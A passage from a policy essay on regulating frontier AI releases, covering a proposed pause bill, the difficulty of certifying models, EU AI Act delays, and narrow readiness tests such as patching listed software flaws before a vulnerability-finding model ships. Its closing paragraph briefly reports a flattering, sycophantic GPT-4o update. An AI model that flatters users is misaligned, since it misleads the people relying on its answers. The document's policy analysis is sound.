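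An endless delay is plausible. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. In effect, the pause would depend on the readiness of Congress and the president to enact those rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. If he is right, the pause could last for years, even if developers solved the problems that prompted it. Sanders and Casar might accept that, since they think continued development is more dangerous than waiting.

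Standards for models can be just as vague. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing that it knew of no safeguards strong enough for such a release. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The difficulty of certification is a reason to make any test specific and to have someone other than the developer judge the result. It doesn't justify testing only models, since they are hard to certify too.

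The testers need to be ready as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules looks like a list of duties, but that its most important tests and audits depend on preparations the blueprint leaves out. The EU had this problem with its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It postponed many of the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

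The Commission had suggested that the rules take effect some months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates alone. A fixed date gives companies more certainty, but it can arrive before anyone is prepared, as the original one did. A release rule could borrow from the Commission's proposal by setting a specific condition and a deadline for deciding what to do if nobody has met it.

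### Narrower tests

A regulator could ask whether defenders had completed a specific task instead of whether society was ready. For a model that is very good at finding software flaws, the regulator could list 200 confirmed critical flaws in widely used programs and require patches for 80% of them before general release. An independent body would count the patches, so everyone could see how close defenders were, and the developer would have a strong reason to pay for the maintainers' work.

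The regulator would have to fix the list of flaws in advance. Suppose maintainers have met the target by patching 160 of the 200 flaws. If the model then finds another 100 critical flaws, the share patched falls from 80% to 53%, although the maintainers have done nothing wrong. And a developer could raise the share by reporting fewer flaws. The regulator should also check whether a sample of hospitals and water companies have installed the patches.

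Volunteer maintainers may still miss the target, and the developer can't force them to work faster, so the rule needs a time limit. Six months is a sensible first guess for attacks on software, since it falls within the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far Chinese open-weight models lag on cyber tasks. After that, keeping a hosted model from the public may do little to stop attackers.

Health advice needs a different test. A developer could repeat the Oxford experiment with its new model and show that people using the model choose the right care at least as often as people using a search engine. Courts could decide whether they have a working rule that makes lawyers verify citations. Schools could check whether teachers have assessments that pupils can't cheat on with a chatbot.

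Failing one of these tests need not delay the whole model. If people make worse medical decisions with a chatbot, the developer can decline to offer it as a health product but still let them use it to write code. If software remains unpatched, the developer can block searches for vulnerabilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and give verified defenders fuller access. Such limits would make a societal test much less likely to permanently block a release, but they work only for hosted models with reliable safeguards. A developer can't impose them on an open-weight model after publishing its parameters, so the model should pass the relevant tests before then.

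Narrow tests can also give false confidence because they cover only the harms someone has thought to measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and a regulator in early 2025 would probably not have had one either. A developer whose model passes every test should therefore still release it to a limited group of users first and be ready to withdraw it.
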